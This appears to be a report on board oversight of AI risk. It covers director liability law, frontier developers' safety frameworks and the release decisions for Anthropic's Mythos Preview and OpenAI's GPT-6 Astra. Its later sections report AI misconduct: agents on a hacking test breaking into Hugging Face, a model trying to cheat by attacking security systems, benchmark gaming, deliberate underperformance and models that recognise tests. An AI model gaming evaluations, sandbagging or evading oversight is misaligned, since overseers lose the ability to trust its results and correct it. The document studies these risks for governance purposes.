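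The last obstacle may shrink, because if a rule such as DORA requires certain protections and directors knowingly leave them out, the company has broken a law as well as suffered an attack. AI is at an earlier stage, and Bafus and colleagues wrote in May 2026 only that oversight of it "may follow this trend". In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court ruled that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, though a shareholder has to prove bad faith against them as well.

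### Three boards

Three hypothetical companies illustrate how these laws differ. Each has an AI assistant that leaks 200,000 customer records through a weakness that a red team had exploited six months earlier and called critical.

The first board never heard about the finding, because a deputy in the security department lowered its rating to "medium" and only critical findings went to the directors. In Delaware the shareholders would almost certainly lose, because the company had a reporting system and no warning reached the board. If the company had no route for such findings and the assistant were its main product, they would have a chance under *Marchand*. A European financial regulator could be stricter with the same directors. DORA makes them responsible for the reporting arrangements, so the regulator could ask why one deputy was able to stop a critical finding.

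Directors at the second company learned of the finding and accepted the risk for three months. They recorded their reasons, limited the assistant's access and paid for more tests, but the leak came in the second month. They have the best defence of the three, because courts rarely second-guess an informed business decision. The company is less well protected, because a regulator could still judge its safeguards inadequate and use the minutes to prove that it knew the risk. FIIG's awareness of the risks counted towards the seriousness of its breach. The directors' position would get worse if they renewed the acceptance four times without reading a test result, because that would start to look like conscious neglect.

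The third board saw "amber, controls in place" for two quarters and asked no questions. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, and the SolarWinds board avoided liability with less to rely on, so these directors would probably be safe there. They would be at greater risk in Australia, where ASIC can itself enforce directors' duty of reasonable care. Corrs says that directors may rely on others but must independently assess what they receive. O'Keefe, Simonis and Inzitari, lawyers who analysed ASIC's letter on frontier AI, list questions directors should now ask, including whether test results and independent checks support the reports they get. The executive who chose the amber rating is probably most at risk, if he knew what it concealed.

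So Delaware law protects the first and third boards nearly as much as the second, and its shareholder suits give directors little reason to ask for detail, while the regulators' rules give them more reason to ask.

### Does liability keep findings off paper?

One view is that liability encourages people to report. Blue Bell's directors fared badly because their minutes didn't mention food safety, while Marriott's directors won because their records showed regular briefings. A UK manager who has to defend the steps she took needs evidence of them. Regulators also create records. ASIC told firms to put its letter before their boards, which Corrs describes as creating an obligation with an audit trail. A director whose minutes record the letter can't easily claim that nobody raised the subject.

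The opposite view is that people avoid writing things that might later appear in court. Delaware's second route to liability depends on what directors knew, so a cautious adviser may prefer that they know less. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, and its complaint quoted an internal presentation that called the company's remote access "not very secure". A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, but by then security chiefs had seen internal documents used against one of their peers. Bafus and colleagues warn that opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain records from AI note-taking tools, and that directors who know they are being recorded may censor themselves.

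A change in Delaware law may push in the same direction. Since March 2025, shareholders who inspect a company's records before suing have mostly been limited to formal documents, such as minutes and papers given to the board. An engineer's email is now harder for them to get than a board paper, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to keep frank warnings in emails and out of board papers.

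The best evidence on this comes from breach investigations. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others for a study of legal privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. They found that lawyers in charge of these investigations often restricted who saw the conclusions and told investigators not to recommend improvements. So the discouraging effect is real in that setting. It may be weaker for routine red-team tests, when no lawsuit is expected, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable study of those.

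Silence seems to help directors when a court or regulator asks what they knew, and to hurt them when it asks whether they had a working system and used it. DORA, the UK and Australian regimes and the FIIG judgment are mostly about the system. Part of FIIG's breach was failing to carry out its own written policies, so a lawyer might conclude that a firm should promise less. But a firm with no policies would have failed the duty to identify its risks and set up controls for them. A UK insurer therefore has more legal reason to write findings down than to hide them. A Delaware company outside the regulated industries has a weaker legal incentive, and its directors would have to insist on written findings because they can't fix a weakness they haven't heard about.

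## How AI developers link testing to release decisions

Companies that build frontier models have to decide whether a model is safe enough for millions of users, and their boards, like the insurer's, depend on management for the test results. Many of these companies have published safety frameworks that set out in advance which results should change the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

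### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would make it too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels. A model at the "High" level adds significantly to an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

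Staff first run automated tests, each with a warning level, which is a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. They can follow up with slower work, such as red teaming by experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, shows how much judgement this involves. One of the biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and its warning level is the experts' score of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused to answer many questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers because someone might find a way round them, which raised the score to 90%. Counted this way, Astra's scores passed the warning level on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated the model as High in biology.

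Other developers have applied similarly cautious reasoning. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In effect, the companies assumed the models had crossed the threshold until evidence showed otherwise.

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and the last covers automated research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If developers would normally achieve a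 ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain, because two years of progress fit into one. Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold twice between April and July, and admits that it has been hard to pin down.

Anthropic no longer lists specific controls for future thresholds because it found that approach too rigid. Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This lets the safeguards change as the technology does, but who judges the argument matters much more than it would with a checklist.

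Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and also describes how the company would handle a model that might resist human control. Before the general release of a model that has reached one of these levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then decides whether the case is adequate.

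### Who decides and what the board sees

Anthropic and OpenAI give the release decision to named posts, which makes their arrangements easier to compare.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | In-house specialists draft a Risk Report, and colleagues criticise it | Staff report to a Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names |
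| What the board sees | The report, the decision and the internal criticism, after approval | Its Safety and Security Committee can see the process and demand reports |
| What the board can do | It must approve a report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors, and any change to the policy | It can reverse a decision or order a different one |

The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally have to approve releases. At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the members and chair of the advisory group and can decide without waiting for its advice. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, has to approve relevant releases, but the policy doesn't cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

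OpenAI's framework concerns harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it allows the chief executive to accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. This arrangement is weak by the insurer's rule for accepting risk. The insurer sends any loss above £250,000 to its board because its chief executive gains from most savings. OpenAI's chief executive also has the most to gain from an early launch.

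A defender could reply that directors meet too rarely and know too little about the science to approve each model, and that a board that had to approve every release might soon do so automatically. The power to reverse a decision is also stronger than the insurer's board usually needs. However, it works best before a release, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo a break-in at a hospital that criminals have already used it to carry out. Both boards could therefore require a few days' notice before the release of any model that has crossed a new threshold.

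Timing is also a problem at Anthropic, which publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model. It publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, but the rule on sending documents to the board covers only the Risk Reports. The board used to approve evaluations in advance. According to the policy's list of changes, Anthropic ended this in October 2024 because the most accurate tests changed too often for it to be practical.

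Bad news can also reach Anthropic's directors by other routes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, receives the same reports and regular briefings. It can demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the board gets a quarterly update on those staff reports. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. These routes are probably more useful to the board than another summary from management, since they don't depend on the people who made the decision.

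### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this with a narrower commitment.

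Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while the others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

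Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has to match them. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

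Critics object that these conditions exclude the situation in which a promise matters most, when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Two months before the change, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry, because each company could truthfully say that it was no worse than the rest. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

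A simplified calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose three careless developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one careful developer has a 1% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 6.8%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to 5.9%. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the others' risk from 2% each to more than about 2.3%, for example because they lose access to the careful company's safety research. Anthropic's case depends on that indirect effect, but its policy includes no estimate of the effect's size. The critics' case depends on the effect being small, or on a pause persuading others to slow down, and nobody has measured that either.

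Anthropic added some protection against abuse of the new rule. When the company relies heavily on the argument that others are just as risky, it must publish what it knows about competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and get explicit approval from the board and the Trust. This gives directors a real decision to make, which is a reasonable substitute for part of the old promise as long as they sometimes refuse.

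OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, allowing itself to lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, announce the adjustment, keep its own protection stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety and security experts disagreed about the new framework, and that some praised the company for publishing it. Google DeepMind has also argued that one company's security measures are worth much less if the others don't adopt them.

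### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025. They based their 65 weighted criteria on principles from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

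| Area | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which companies could improve without waiting for new science. This part of the study covers decision-making, advice and challenge to management, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Its criteria include having people whose job is to challenge management's decisions on risk, and a way of reporting risk to the board. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, scoring 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving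 internal audit. In 2023, Schuett found no sign of an internal audit function at any frontier developer, so the documents suggest slow progress.

The researchers also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which makes it hard for a board to hold managers to a limit.

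Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company controls 18% of its risk. A company could score badly and still manage its risks well, or write an excellent framework and ignore it. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study, so its 34% applies to a version that still had the old pause commitment.

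Bengio and colleagues reach the compatible but more general conclusion that most risk management by developers is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to require some practices. In a foreword to their report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and points to a shortage of quantitative benchmarks.

### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

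In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking skill, although the company's policy has no threshold for cyber attack that would have required this. The version in force on 7 April dated from 2 April, and Anthropic lists no removal of a cyber threshold among its later changes. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions that depend on the company's risk assessments, and the chief executive and the officer together have the final say on a Risk Report. Because the policy set no cyber rule, it doesn't establish who had to approve this restriction, or whether the board or the Trust had to be told beforehand.

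Anthropic deserves credit for restricting a model when its own rules didn't require it. But because no rule governed the decision, outsiders can't tell from the policy which test result would have led to a general release, or what had to change before more customers could use the model. A future chief executive under more commercial pressure could make the opposite choice with the same evidence and still comply with the policy.

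Anthropic's rules on publication have a similar gap. The company must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or when an internal model poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research. A model that is dangerous mainly because of its hacking ability and is released to about 50 organisations may meet neither condition. Anthropic published a lot about Mythos Preview anyway. Directors could close the gap by asking management to add a cyber threshold, as OpenAI has.

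### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision is easier to follow because the company had a written threshold. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The background was that AI agents taking ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's hacking tests, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe most of the sequence of events.

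| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient |
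| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work |
| 9 September | Added caveats to the published evidence on the model's behaviour |

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety but couldn't give it ideas. Working with up to 64 assistant agents, Astra broke into a hardened web browser in 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found unknown flaws in an operating system and got from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. Its perfect score on a public benchmark was less convincing, since OpenAI noticed it using a flaw it remembered from training.

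The evidence for rating Astra Critical was mixed. Irregular saw it succeed against browsers, phones and cloud databases but not against any fully hardened target. OpenAI had to judge whether those successes amounted to "many" well-protected systems, and it chose the stricter reading. A company loses time by rating its own model Critical, which makes the rating more believable, but the rating also advertises how capable the model is. The UK institute's Zero Energy tests in December were consistent with the rating.

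The Safety Advisory Group recommended release, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, as the framework prescribes. The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, software that monitors for misuse, and monitoring that can stop the model if it exceeds its instructions. The model alone refused 91.5% of a set of deliberately difficult attempts to get help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one attempt in twelve got past the first layer. Four outside red teams attacked the model and its safeguards together and found no bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The company doesn't report how many attempts they made, so readers can't calculate an upper bound as the insurer could for its chatbot.

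Several things are missing from the public record:

- The internal safeguards report is longer than the public summary. OpenAI withheld details that could help attackers, which is reasonable, but the advisory group's reasoning is missing too.
- The account of the decision doesn't mention the board's committee, so readers can't tell whether any director reviewed the release beforehand.
- The 2025 framework spells out a High standard for safeguards but no Critical one. OpenAI described what it had added for Astra, but readers have no Critical standard in the framework to compare it with.

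The third omission affects whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards for a Critical model. In August, OpenAI paused only the work that didn't yet meet the new controls and continued some smaller-scale work. That was enough if the new controls were the safeguards it had to specify; otherwise, it should have stopped all development of Astra. The framework doesn't assign that decision to anyone, but the board committee is the obvious choice because management has an interest in the answer.

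The release came 27 days after the first announcement. If a board meets once every 13 weeks, the chance that a scheduled meeting falls within such a period is about 30%. Directors who want a say in a decision like this need an escalation trigger, and "we cannot rule out Critical" would make a good one.

### When the model suspects a test

Both decisions depended partly on evidence about how the model behaves, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release Claude model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it could do otherwise.

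OpenAI says a model "metagames" when it reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it, and "games oversight" only when it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The 96% figure is closer to a measure of metagaming, and it doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. Suspicion might even lead a model to behave worse, if it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

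Still, a worst case shows how much weaker the evidence from a clean result could be. Suppose testers run 300 trials, the model never misbehaves, and it suspects it is being tested in 96% of them. If suspicion always makes it behave well, only the other 12 trials provide information. The 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour then rises from 1% to 22%. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test would pass all 300 trials about 30% of the time. The bound could be higher still, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

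A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens some "tested and held" results more than others. It matters most in tests of what the model will choose to do, such as whether the insurer's agent would use a login it found by accident. It matters less in tests of attacks by outsiders, though a suspicious model may read an odd invoice more carefully than usual. It matters very little for controls outside the model, such as software that stops the agent after 50 payments a day, because the limit holds whatever the model believes.

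Capability tests have a related weakness, because a low score proves little unless the model was trying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers instructed it to evade monitoring. This is a reason to trust its Critical rating for cyber attack more than the finding that it falls below High in AI self-improvement, since a model that breaks into a browser has shown that it can. To address this problem, OpenAI's framework requires either a method that makes the model try its best or a cautious estimate of what it could do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

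After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a honeypot test in which models got very difficult hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests. Astra never did, which is a large improvement. But on 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the tests' limits to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting. It told readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. Directors should have that caveat before they make a decision.

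Bengio and colleagues had already warned in February that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Organisations that buy these models can't solve that problem, but they can adjust their reports. The insurer could record whether the model mentioned being tested, beside the number of attempts, and downgrade a result from "tested" to "inferred" if the model mentioned it in most attempts. The insurer could also insert test invoices into the agent's ordinary work, as it does with the 50 false claims for its handlers, and check the agent's real decisions after launch.

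### What governments require

Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules that now refer to developers' frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The EU published the code in July 2025, and signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

Under the code, they should also assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. This closely resembles the three lines model with a board above it. The company's management body oversees the risks in its supervisory role, for example through a committee, while executives own them. Assurance providers, such as internal auditors, report to that supervisory body or another independent one. A company can't satisfy the code by making its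 chief executive responsible for everything.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company has applied the code. The directors of the company's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, and material changes to the document go both to them and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This satisfies the need for a named body, but the parent company's chief executive makes release decisions, and the document gives no detail about how the subsidiary's directors could challenge or stop one.

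The new document also uses a lower threshold for serious harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the older *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyber attack that killed 200 hospital patients would meet the new threshold but might not meet the older one. OpenAI's directors therefore need to know which definition management used when it told them a risk was acceptable.

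California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Published commitments therefore carry some legal weight, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. A court could recognise a breach of a promise to pause at a stated test score, but probably not of a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Because $1 million is a small sum for a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year, the law's effect may depend more on embarrassment than on the fine.

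The newest American arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

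The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the standards, and an auditor who starts in December will have little to check except the company's own framework. When directors at the six companies approve the contract, they could ask the auditor to also check whether the last release followed the company's written rules, whether the decision-makers saw the test results and their caveats beforehand, and whether anyone without a stake in the launch had the power to stop it.
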